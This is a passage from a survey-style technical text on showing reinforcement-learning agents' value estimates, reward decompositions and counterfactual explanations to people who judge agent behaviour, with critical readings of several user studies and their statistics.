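Themis trains its agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) designed in *Soft Actor-Critic* to collect reward while acting as randomly as possible. The agent gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions, so a state's "value" includes expected bonuses as well as expected reward. The bonus encourages exploration, and a number called the temperature, $\alpha$, sets how much it counts.

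Atari games have a fixed list of actions, so Themis uses the version that Christodoulou (2019) derived in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*. Its critic networks output an action value for every action. The state value then follows from a calculation that also uses the policy's probabilities:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 45 to a step right and 44 to a step left, the temperature is 1, and the agent goes right 73% of the time. The average action value is 44.7, and the entropy bonus adds 0.6, so the state value is 45.3. A participant who saw these values might reasonably wonder how the state can be worth more than the best available move.

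The bonus for the current choice is small, but the action values also include the bonuses for all later choices. Themis adjusts the temperature to keep the entropy near 98% of its maximum, and counts each step for 1% less than the one before. For an agent with four actions in a very long game, the future bonuses add up to about 136 times the temperature. A state just before the end of the game has almost none of these bonuses left. The critic can therefore rate one clip far above another purely because the agent has more time left to act randomly, which doesn't matter to the person comparing the clips.

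In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) kept the entropy bonus for the policy but trained the critic on ordinary rewards. Across 20 Atari games, this change alone greatly improved the discrete algorithm's scores, which gives researchers a good reason to remove the bonus from the critic. Removing it would also make the displayed number an estimate of future reward, with later rewards discounted.

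The agent's value estimates can still be poor. Using the lower of two critics' estimates limits overestimation, but *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) attributes the discrete version's failures to underestimated action values and an unstable policy. An agent may also have learned little early in training. In Christodoulou's results after 100,000 steps without tuning, the average score was −20.98 in *Pong* and 0.7 in *Breakout*, both slightly worse than random play. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent scored 691, compared with 235 for random play.

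A critic can be accurate even if the agent plays badly, since predicting defeat for a losing agent is correct. But if the agent would lose from almost any position, accurate values will be low everywhere and give little help in comparing two clips.

### A value that rests on earlier answers

Apart from the entropy bonus, the critic's estimate depends on people's earlier answers, and Themis can show an explanation of that estimate to the person answering next. In the first round, no preference has shaped the reward model yet and the replay buffer contains rewards for visiting varied states, so the critic's estimate is unrelated to what people want.

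This circularity could preserve an error. Suppose one clip shows the agent collecting a coin, and the other shows it collecting a token whose value is known to be 2. Participants value coins at 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model they would choose the coin clip 27% of the time. The reward model wrongly values coins at 3, so the display favours the coin clip. If half of all answers instead follow the display, the coin clip wins 63% of the time, and a model fitted to many such answers values coins at 2.55. That is still above 2, so the display still favours the coin clip and the next round gives 2.55 again.

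If the model had started with coins at 0, the same people would have produced an estimate of 0.14. Collecting more answers doesn't fix either error, because the display influences every new batch in the same way. If fewer than about a third of the answers followed the display, the coin clip would no longer get most of the answers, and the estimate would end up below 2, though still not at 1. The assumption that half of the answers follow the display is invented, and the Themis paper has no data on how often people would follow an explanation.

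Choosing pairs on which the estimators disagree makes the problem worse, because people then see explanations where the reward model is least certain. Suppose the three estimators score a coin at 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0, so a critic trained on the average will treat coins as irrelevant. An accurate heat map of that critic would leave the coins unmarked, even though the pair was chosen because the estimators disagree about coins.

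The environment's true reward is the only source that avoids the circularity. Outside experiments with an assigned goal, though, a system that had this reward would not need to ask people for their preferences.

The current reward model depends on earlier answers, but it doesn't forecast anything, so people can compare it directly with what happens in the clip. A participant who sees that the model assigns 3 to a coin can disagree with that specific value. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, show that looking inside a reward model can reveal its weaknesses. They trained a second network to learn how much each state matters to the preferences, with a penalty that pushed the importance of most states towards zero. In the shooting game *BeamRider*, the learned reward had two faults that a single state value would hide. It left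 the exact start of an event uncertain, and it didn't distinguish between states close together in time.

An early critic is the least reliable of the three. Its estimates include the reward model's errors, its own forecasting errors and the entropy bonus, and they describe a policy that will soon change. Chouliaras and colleagues reset the critics before training on a new reward model, which removes estimates based on the old one but means the critics must learn again. The critic also covers what happens after the clip, which people take into account, and that argues for showing it late in training, if at all. Early on, the reward model is easier for a person to check, but Themis has ready-made switches only for actions and state values. The same concerns apply to systems that print action values as numbers or divide a value into bars for separate rewards, whenever those figures come from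 a learned reward.

### What the tests covered

Chouliaras and colleagues tested the training system on *Pong*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*, with 500,000 training steps. The queries were answered by synthetic teachers, programs that always preferred the clip with the higher total true reward. On average, agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, or somewhat better. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the learned-reward agent's relative score dropped sharply at times, seemingly after each refit of the reward model. Chouliaras and colleagues attribute these drops to the agent having to adapt to changed rewards.

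These results support the claim that Themis can learn a reward function from preferences, but the conditions were favourable. The teachers compared clips by partial return, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, without the foresight that people showed in the delivery game. The published comparison gives only percentage differences between two agents, so it doesn't show how well either one played.

Turning on the explanations made the experiments take longer but changed nothing else, because a synthetic teacher adds up rewards and doesn't use the heat maps. In the published algorithm, Themis generates explanations only when the teacher is human.

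The other test measured whether the website could handle many users at once. Up to 1,000 simulated users logged in, watched videos and submitted scripted answers. The website responded slowly in the first minute, but its median response time at peak load was below 0.1 seconds on an ordinary six-core desktop computer. This result is useful for planning a large study, but it doesn't show how people judge clips.

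Chouliaras and colleagues do not report testing whether explanations change people's answers, and say only that explanations could lead to better feedback. Their platform has most of the features needed for such a test. Researchers can set how many times participants see each pair of clips and can run several groups at once, so one group could judge the pairs with explanations and another could judge the same pairs without them. If the researchers also assigned the reward function, they could check whether explanations moved people's answers towards that function or towards the critic's current estimate.

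## Q-values and value maps as explanations

In experiments, researchers have shown people the value estimates of agents that had finished learning, but asked them to predict behaviour rather than compare it. The most direct test is in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, whose 2025 version describes two experiments that compare showing an agent's values with giving an explanation in words and with giving no explanation.

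### Two routes to a green square

In the first experiment, an agent drawn as a red triangle has to reach a green square on a small grid. It can start by moving up or down, and coloured shapes lie along the way. Stepping on a dangerous shape subtracts 1 point and ends the attempt, while the other shapes are harmless. Reaching the square earns up to 1 point, and the amount shrinks with each step.

Participants guessed which way the agent would go and then saw the right answer. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one of these displays:

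- **Heat map:** each cell's colour showed the highest action value the agent had learned there.
- **Average Q-values:** the researchers simulated both routes to the end and averaged the agent's values along each. In their example, the average was 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down.
- **Experiential explanation:** a sentence compared the routes in words. For example, going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, so going up felt safer.

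The averages show which route the agent prefers but not why. Going down might take the agent close to a dangerous shape, or it might take longer. The critic might also be wrong. Any of these could produce a gap of 0.18, but they lead to different predictions on the next map. Someone who attributes the gap to the shape would look for that colour again, while someone who attributes it to distance would count the cells on each route.

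The gap of 0.18 is also hard to interpret. Under the published reward rule, no attempt can earn more than 1 point, so 9.84 can't be an expected reward on that scale. The only explanation on the screens reproduced in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* was that a higher value made a path more favourable, so participants couldn't tell whether the gap was trivial or decisive.

Averaging adds another problem, because an agent chooses by the value of each action at the decision point, not by the average along a route. In the corridor example, the direct walk passes through states worth 45, 46, 47, 48 and 49, which average 47. If the agent instead steps back and forth twice just before the goal, it wastes four moves and earns 4 less, but its average rises to 47.7 because it spends longer in valuable cells, so a display of averages would favour the worse route.

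A heat map keeps the detail that averaging removes. A viewer might notice that values drop around the blue shapes, but she has to find that pattern herself. A cell can also have a low value because it is far from the goal.

### How the influence predictors supply a reason

The experiential explanations rely on extra networks called influence predictors. Each one tracks a single source of reward, which in this grid means either the goal or the dangerous shapes. The networks learn from the agent's experience during training but never affect what it does. They ignore whether a reward is positive or negative and learn only its size:

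$$U_c(s,a)=|r^c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

Here $U_c$ is the influence of source $c$, $r^c$ is the reward from that source on the current move, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the grid. A move onto a dangerous shape therefore has an influence of 1, a move that ends one step away has 0.5, and a move that ends two steps away has 0.25. The formula always uses the quickest route to the shape, so a high influence means that danger is close, even if the agent would never step on the shape.

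When a person asks why the agent didn't go the other way, the software works out an answer in four steps:

1. It simulates the agent's own route and the route the person suggested.
2. It averages each source's influence along both routes.
3. It drops any source whose influence is similar on both.
4. It puts the remaining sources into a sentence template, using names that the designers wrote for them.

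This reconstructs the agent's reasons from outside, so the researchers checked how well it matched the agent's behavior. The action with the highest goal influence minus danger influence was the one the agent took 72% of the time. Agreement was 83% where an influence exceeded 0.1, and above 90% at higher thresholds. The sentences are therefore most reliable near the goal or a danger. Elsewhere, the predictors can indicate a different action from the one the agent took.

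### Did the values help people predict?

The researchers recruited 81 adults through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and randomly assigned them to the four groups. In the first round, the software chose the dangerous shape after each participant had guessed, so that the guess was always wrong. That shape stayed dangerous for the next two rounds, which tested what the participant had learned.

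| Display | Participants | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-values | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heat map | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| No explanation | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Both groups that saw a value display did slightly better than the group that saw no explanation, though the difference amounts to very few people. With average Q-values, 14 of 21 participants got both rounds right, compared with 11 of 20 who saw only the correct answers. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −18 to +41. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the value displays helped, but it is too small to rule out a useful benefit.

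The odds of getting both rounds right (the number of people who succeeded divided by the number who didn't) were about 4.9 times as high with the experiential explanation as with no explanation. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiential explanation's lead over the two value displays was not statistically significant.

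The explanations differed more clearly in people's ratings than in their predictions. On a five-point scale, people rated the experiential explanation 4.4 for being understandable, compared with 3.3 for average Q-values and 3.0 for the heat map. They also found it significantly more satisfying and complete than the heat map. It had the highest average rating on every quality except trust.

In written comments, 17 of the 21 people who saw experiential explanations called them useful, as did 10 of the 21 who saw average Q-values and 6 of the 19 who saw the heat map. One participant wrote of the heat map, "I tried to read the chart but found it confusing and unclear." The experiential explanations also left questions unanswered, and one participant asked what made purple circles feel safer than blue squares.

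The researchers also classified the reasons people gave for their predictions. In the experiential group, 71% used the kinds of information their explanation contained, compared with 28% in the average Q-value group and 21% in the heat map group. The Q-value and heat map groups relied heavily on what they had seen the agent do before, much like the people who had no explanation. They apparently found little in the values that they could apply to a new map.

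However, the experiential explanation named the dangerous colour, which participants needed to know in the later rounds, so the comparison isn't purely between numbers and words. A note saying "blue squares are dangerous", with no analysis of the agent behind it, might have worked just as well. Showing the averages together with that note would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Values in a more complicated game

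The second experiment used *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*. An agent called Jade collects materials and makes tools on the way to finding a diamond. The researchers replaced the pictures so that trees looked like rocks and zombies looked like ducks, which stopped participants from relying on what they knew about similar games. They left out the heat map because Jade may cross the same cell at different stages of the task, so a single colour wouldn't describe the cell's value.

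The experiment randomly assigned 96 new participants to three groups. Everyone predicted one of Jade's decisions, saw the answer with or without an explanation, and then answered a question about a later decision. The value group saw, for instance, that getting wood was worth 6.99 from the sparse forest and 5.59 from the dense forest. The experiential group read that the sparse forest led Jade to prioritise building a table and tools, while the dense forest would have made her think about her health and dangerous zombies.

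| Display | Correct before explanation | Correct on later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 41% | 72% |
| Jade's values | 28% | 28% |
| No explanation | 38% | 34% |

The value group gave nine correct answers out of 32 both before and after seeing the values. The experiential group improved significantly. On the later decision, its odds of a correct answer were about 4.9 times those of the group with no explanation and 6.5 times those of the value group. The published odds ratio is 2.55, which matches the odds within the experiential group (23 right to 9 wrong), not a comparison between groups.

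The questions favoured the experiential explanation, though. The correct answer on the later decision corresponded to the source that influenced Jade most. Another task asked participants to rank those sources, and the experiential group made significantly smaller errors there too. The value group had no information about the ranking because Jade's values combine all the sources into one total. The results show that a total doesn't reveal an agent's priorities, but the tasks didn't test what a total can convey, such as which of two options the agent rates higher and by how much.

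People who made good predictions also didn't always feel they understood Jade. One participant in the experiential group answered every question correctly but complained that they didn't know her goal and so couldn't make sense of her motivation. Another decided that the ducks were evil robots. Most differences in satisfaction between the groups were not significant.

### When people can reason from Q-values

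Some people can use Q-values to work out why an agent chose an action. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. In one example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step gives a reward of -1, and completing the trip gives 20. The interface shows each available action as a tile coloured by its Q-value, and hovering over a tile shows the exact number.

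Users can also ask why the agent chose an action, why it didn't choose another, or when it takes a given action. To answer, the software fits a decision tree to the agent's policy and displays the conditions that lead to each action. In the examples, the tree reproduced at least 99% of the policy.

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning tried PolicyExplainer and a text-only interface. They then explored PolicyExplainer freely for ten minutes while thinking aloud. Four of them found the Q-values intuitive. One noticed that two moves had slightly lower values than the best move, and explained that those two would use up a step and leave the taxi where it was.

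That explanation works because the taxi's task is simple. Every step has the same penalty and every successful trip earns the same reward, so a lower Q-value mostly means a longer trip. A viewer who knows those rules can infer the wasted step from the Q-value. In the grid with the green square, the same gap in Q-values could come from distance or danger, and a viewer who knew the rules still couldn't tell which.

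Mishra and colleagues also describe a case where Q-values leave a user needing further explanation. A robot that can carry two boxes always delivers them one at a time. An imagined user sees that picking up the second box has a slightly lower Q-value than moving on, which seems wrong to him. He asks why the robot didn't pick up the second box and finds out that it only picks up a box when its hands are empty, but he still doesn't know why it learned to do this.

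The students' comments show that people new to reinforcement learning can sometimes reason correctly from Q-values, but not how common this is. Four of the ten students praised the Q-values, and even if the ten were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. All ten also had training in computer science. The six who didn't praise the Q-values may have understood them or ignored them.

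The comments also cannot show that Q-values helped anyone understand the taxi, because the students saw them alongside animations, state diagrams and the conditions from the decision tree. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer to the text interface, but several found the text so long that they gave up on some of it. They also rated their own understanding and told the experimenter when they thought they had understood, but they took no prediction test to check this. An HIV researcher who reviewed a version for drug recommendations suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values.

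### Showing what would have had to be different

An explanation can also leave out values and show a change in the world that would have led the agent to choose another action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate such explanations as pictures. A world model is a network that learns to predict the next state from the present state and the agent's action. The researchers trained a second model to do the reverse, predicting the previous state from a later state and the action that led to it.

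Suppose a user expected a coffee-making robot to pick up a cup, but the robot walked past it. The forward model predicts what would have happened next if the robot had picked up the cup. The reverse model then generates a picture of what the robot would have expected to see just before picking it up. If the cup is on the left in the picture but on the right in the real kitchen, the user has a good clue that someone moved it.

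To test this, the researchers trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in one fixed layout, and deliberately made them so dependent on it that small changes would disrupt them. They then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded videos of the results. Seventy participants watched the videos and looked at four snapshots from each. Of these participants, 37 chosen at random also saw the generated picture beside each snapshot. Everyone had to identify the cause of the disruption by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

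| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% | 11.9 |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% | 12.8 |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% | 4.4 |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% | 7.0 |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% | 5.1 |

The overall test treats four answers from the same person as if they came from four people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But the difference was also significant in each scenario separately (p < 0.006), so the main finding doesn't depend on that test. Even with the pictures, most people didn't notice that an object the agent didn't need had been removed.

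Participants who saw the pictures reported a lower cognitive load, meaning less mental effort and strain (p ≈ 0.0001). They were also more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004) and trusted the system more (p ≈ 0.03). They had more to look at but took about the same time, 3.6 minutes per scenario compared with 3.7 without the pictures.

Higher trust isn't clearly a good result here, since everyone had just watched the agents struggle in four different ways. A person might reasonably trust an agent more after learning that someone had moved the cup, or might trust it more because the error report looked thorough. The questionnaire can't distinguish these reasons. Singh and colleagues also had no group that saw Q-values, so their study can't show whether pictures work better than values. Like the sentence about blue obstacles, the pictures draw attention to a specific object that people can look at for themselves.

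### Predicting an agent is not the same as preferring its behaviour

The prediction and diagnosis tasks all had answers the researchers could check, such as the agent's next move or the object they had hidden. A participant who has learned that the agent avoids blue squares will correctly predict that it goes up. Whether she prefers that route depends on whether she minds the blue squares, which the researchers did not ask.

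The experiential explanations also depended on knowing the rewards in advance. The designers could label the blue squares "dangerous" in the templates because they knew about the penalty. A system that learns rewards from preferences has only provisional estimates of them, so the same template could label blue squares dangerous because of a few early answers.

Knowing why an agent failed could also change a person's preference. Suppose one clip shows the coffee robot failing because someone hid the cup, and another shows it making coffee by a needlessly long route. A person who knows about the cup may excuse the robot and prefer the clip that ends without coffee. That could be a fair judgement of the robot's decisions, but an algorithm that compares partial returns would count that preference as evidence that making coffee matters less.

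## Splitting a value into its parts

Jade's values for the two forests revealed little about her priorities because each was a single total. Reward decomposition keeps the total and shows its parts. The designer writes the reward function as a sum of named components, such as speed and safety, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. Earlier researchers had done this to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

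### Two routes worth 10 and 9

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through a busy corridor or a quieter side corridor. Its designers reward speed and safety, and it has learned these action values:

| | Busy corridor | Side corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16 | 10 |
| Safety | −6 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The totals show only that the robot slightly prefers the busy corridor. They would be the same if both routes had a safety value of −6 and speed values of 16 and 15, in which case few people would object to the robot's choice. In the table, though, the robot gives up 5 points of safety to gain 6 points of speed. Someone who cares twice as much about safety as the designers would value the busy corridor at 16 − 12 = 4 and the side corridor at 10 − 2 = 8, so she would send the robot down the side corridor.

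She needs the parts to work this out, but her new totals assume the robot keeps driving as it does now. A robot trained on her priorities might slow down in the busy corridor and make it safer. Like any displayed value, the −6 also combines the chance of an outcome with the penalty assigned to it. It could mean a 60% chance of a bump with a 10-point penalty or a 6% chance of a collision with a 100-point penalty, and she may accept the estimated chance but disagree with the penalty.

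A display usually draws each part as a bar. Juozapaitis and colleagues also plot the differences between two actions, here +6 for speed and −5 for safety. When there are many components, they shorten the list to a "minimal sufficient explanation". For example, the busy corridor might gain 6 on speed but lose 4 on safety and 1 on noise. The method first finds the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, which is speed alone. It then keeps just enough disadvantages to show why the agent needed those advantages, which is safety alone. The resulting display summarizes the robot's choice fairly, but it omits noise, so a person who cares mostly about noise can't see the difference that matters most to her.

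### When the parts describe different plans

The parts add up because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In symbols, for components $c$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Splitting a value into components requires calculating every component for the same future behaviour. An early learning method called HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) doesn't meet this requirement, because it trains each component as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component.

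The corridor from earlier shows how HRA can go wrong. Its reward comes from the goal, the coins and the moves. For a first step to the right, the correct parts are 50, 0 and −5, which add up to 45. HRA calculates the coin part as if the agent will turn back for all three coins, but the moves part as if it will walk straight to the goal. The parts are then 50, 3 and −5, which add up to 48, a total the agent can't earn on any route. When the agent is one cell from the goal, this error changes what it does. Stepping into the goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49, but stepping back seems to be worth 50 + 3 − 3 = 50, so the agent keeps stepping back and returning, and never reaches the goal.

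Juozapaitis and colleagues saw much the same thing in a small grid world. An HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept moving into a wall until the attempt ended, because its gold component still expected to collect some gold later. The researchers fixed this by first finding the next action with the highest total, $a^+$, and then updating every component towards the value of that one action:

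$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

They proved that this method learns the correct parts when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, although in the grid world the learned parts were very close to the true ones.

Decomposition also works in agents that choose actions with a separate network, as Themis's do. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies it to a broad class of these agents to help designers diagnose why learning fails. In Themis, the entropy bonus could have its own bar instead of inflating the state value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) splits the forecast by time instead of by type of reward. In a preference query, splitting the forecast at the end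 of the clip would separate what the viewer has just watched from what the critic predicts.

### Bars and heat maps in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. None of them had majored in computer science or taken a course in AI. (This is the full account of the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, not a second one.)

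The researchers built a game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants, and must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when its own side suffers. Participants worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in a session of about two hours. Each time, they predicted the target, explained their guess, and then saw what the agent did. The groups differed in what else they saw at that stage:

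- **Control:** no explanation.
- **Saliency:** heat maps of the objects that most affected the agent's estimate. The software changed one object at a time, for example from friend to enemy, and measured how far the estimate moved.
- **Reward bars:** the agent's forecast for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, under each of the four possible attacks. That made 24 bars.
- **Combined:** the bars and the heat maps.

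At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies before friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer details and subtracted a few for misconceptions.

The combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over the control group. People who saw bars, with or without heat maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The equivalent result for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

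The scoring probably favoured the bars. People earned a quarter of the basic marks for writing that the agent maximises its score, and the bars show the points forecast for each action. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. The heat maps may have helped by raising questions for people to check against the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) recommends using such maps in roughly this way, because the explanations people draw from them are often subjective and impossible to disprove.

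No group predicted the agent's actions best overall, and none clearly improved with practice. The bars helped most when an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected the agent to defend the city, but it attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy to attack. Both groups with bars predicted this best, apparently because the bars had shown them that forts were worth more. At three other decisions, the combined group did worst and the control group did best. In one, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while someone in the combined group tried to weigh several factors from the maps and guessed wrong.

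The bars also changed what people looked at. Participants who saw only bars mentioned the current state of the game in 9.1 of their 14 explanations on average, compared with 11.6 in the control group. They often tried to guess what the next set of bars would look like and used that guess to choose the target. Bars could cause the same problem in preference queries, where people should judge mainly from the clip.

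People who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only heat maps (p = 0.007). The combined group felt more time pressure than the sum of the separate effects of bars and heat maps would predict (p = 0.015). This group had up to four times as many heat maps to study as the saliency group, so the extra pressure may come more from the amount of material than from the combination. Everyone had eight minutes for most decisions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically spent only a few seconds on a query, which is too little time to read 24 bars.

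### A fault that the bars revealed

Researchers could see a fault in the strategy game agent from its bars. Its learning method, SARSA, estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. Some of those moves hit friendly units, so the agent forecast heavy losses from friendly damage even when it attacked an enemy. After training, the agent stopped making random moves and apparently never attacked a friendly unit when it had another option, but it still forecast those losses.

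Only eight participants showed that they had noticed this "paranoia", as Anderson and colleagues call it. All eight had seen bars, but 54 others who saw bars didn't mention it. A single total would have hidden the fault from everyone. In a preference query, though, a person who trusted the bar might reject a good attack because of friendly damage that was never going to happen, and the reward model would be trained as if the person really disliked the attack.

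### Showing what the other action would have led to

Later studies used bars to help people work out an agent's priorities, the task bars seem best suited to. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained driving agents and *Pacman* agents with different priorities, then asked people which of two rewards each agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. Participants who saw still images with bars did significantly better than those who watched short videos without bars, both in the driving study (127 people) and in the *Pacman* study (159 people).

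The *Pacman* result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the right answers partly by inspecting the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed. They couldn't determine the answers from the reward function alone. An ordinary pill earns the fewest points, but the maze has so many that an agent with no special weighting still focuses on them. A tall bar can therefore mean that a reward is large or just that it is common.

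Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added the missing picture. Their method, COViz, produces a video of what the agent did and what would have happened if it had acted differently:

1. At each point in a simulated drive, the software notes the agent's first and second choices of action.
2. It forces the second choice, lets the agent carry on as usual, and records a short stretch of seven states.
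3. It returns to the original point and continues with the first choice.
4. It shows both futures in one video, with the alternative car as a red rectangle that moves away from the real one.

The researchers showed four scenarios per agent, chosen because the critic gave very different values to the states where the two futures ended. Three driving agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants again said which reward each agent cared about more.

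In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of display for all three agents. In the second, 49 people used a different display for each agent, so they could compare the displays. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's behaviour only | 31% | Not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
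| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than every other display, while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly. In the second study, the combination was always shown last, so practice may have helped, but that can't explain the first study's result. Amitai and colleagues describe all the explanations as better than guessing. That is true if people could also answer "indifferent", which would put guessing at about 33%. With only two possible answers, guessing would be 50%, and neither COViz alone nor the bars alone would beat it.

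*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) reports the same pattern for contrastive highlights, an earlier version of COViz, in studies with 90 and 50 participants. The designs and numbers are similar enough that the two papers may share data, so it would be unwise to count them as four separate studies.

Combining the video with the bars helped most with an agent that earned 8 for the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes. A car often has to change lanes to reach the right-hand one, so a viewer who sees only the video can't tell which reward led to the move. The bars separate the two rewards, but viewers need the video to see whether a tall bar for lane changes leads to one useful change or to weaving through traffic.

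The video can be uninformative if the agent corrects the forced action and returns to its original path. When the researchers instead picked scenarios by how often they occurred, the scenarios were less informative, and people who saw a single explanation did worse than chance. Only people who saw the combined explanations still did better than chance.

People didn't necessarily prefer the displays that helped them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. In the first study, the group that saw only ordinary videos gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but had the lowest score. The differences in satisfaction weren't significant, but they give no reason to choose a display by how much people say they enjoy it.

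### Judging a plan by a given set of priorities

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) assigned 99 people priorities in the form of a price list for a delivery robot's travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Each person then judged whether the robot's plans were the best available at those prices. About half the plans came from a robot with different priorities.

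Everyone saw the plan on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw one to three alternative plans, what each would gain and lose, and a statement that the robot had judged the gain not worth the loss. The odds of a correct verdict were 3.8 times as high in this group (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

Plans that didn't match the price list were harder to judge. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had a 44% chance of correctly rejecting one, and the alternatives raised this to 75%. For plans that did match, the chance of a correct judgment rose from 68% to 89%. People were about as confident with the mismatched plans as with the others, so they apparently didn't sense when they were more likely to be wrong.

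Both groups saw the parts of the plan's value, so the parts alone can't explain the improvement. The alternatives gave people something to compare the parts with. A preference query already provides a second option, so such an explanation may add less there. The display also kept forecasts separate from prices by giving time in minutes and collisions as an expected number, so people could apply the price list themselves. If a system that learns from preferences had a reward model that was a weighted sum of named features, it could do the same by showing the expected amount of each feature without the learned weight.

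### A concern that has no bar

In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, the price list covered the same three concerns as the robot's plans, but real viewers may care about something the designers left out. In the driving studies, for example, every agent lost 3 points for a crash, but only the three positive rewards had bars. A crash also ended the drive, which would shorten the other bars, but no bar showed how much risk of crashing the agent expected to take. Participants could overlook this without penalty because the questions covered only the rewards with bars, but someone choosing which car to ride in might care most about crashes.

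A missing component can mislead people even if every bar is correct. Suppose the hospital robot's side corridor runs past a ward where patients are asleep. The woman who doubles the weight on safety would also take off 6 points for waking them. The side corridor is then worth 8 − 6 = 2 to her, and the busy corridor is still worth 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she would choose the busy corridor 88% of the time. If the bars lead her to consider only speed and safety, she values the side corridor at 8 and the busy one at 4, and chooses the side corridor 98% of the time.

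The robot's forecasts are accurate and the parts of the value add up to the total, so no check on the decomposition would catch the problem. An extra bar for "everything else" would show zero, because the robot's reward function has no other terms. Her answers matter most here, since a reward model that can detect the ward could learn from them that she wants the robot to stay away, but not if she follows the bars when she answers.

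If the reward model itself can represent only speed and safety, however, it can fit an honest vote for the busy corridor only by giving less weight to safety, which is the opposite of what she wants. A better display can't fix that, because the model has no way to represent her reason.

Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components matter to them and building the decomposition around their answers. That would help only with concerns people can name in advance. A video of the outcome can show the sleeping patients even if nobody has defined a reward for them, but the viewer still has to notice them. In the strategy game, people who had bars to read referred less often to the game itself.

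## Displaying regret or total score beside each clip

The studies of reward bars asked people what an agent would do or which rewards it valued most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added numbers to actual preference queries. In their main experiment, participants compared clips from the delivery game while seeing each clip's partial return, its regret, or neither. Showing the numbers changed many of their answers.

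### What participants saw

The van and the rewards were the same as in Knox and colleagues' study. Participants learned the rewards by driving the van around practice maps. As they drove, all three groups saw four figures:

- **Score:** the partial return so far.
- **Best possible score from start:** the value of the starting state.
- **Best possible score given your moves:** the score so far plus the value of the van's current state.
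- **Opportunity cost:** how much the route taken has lowered the best possible score, which is its regret.

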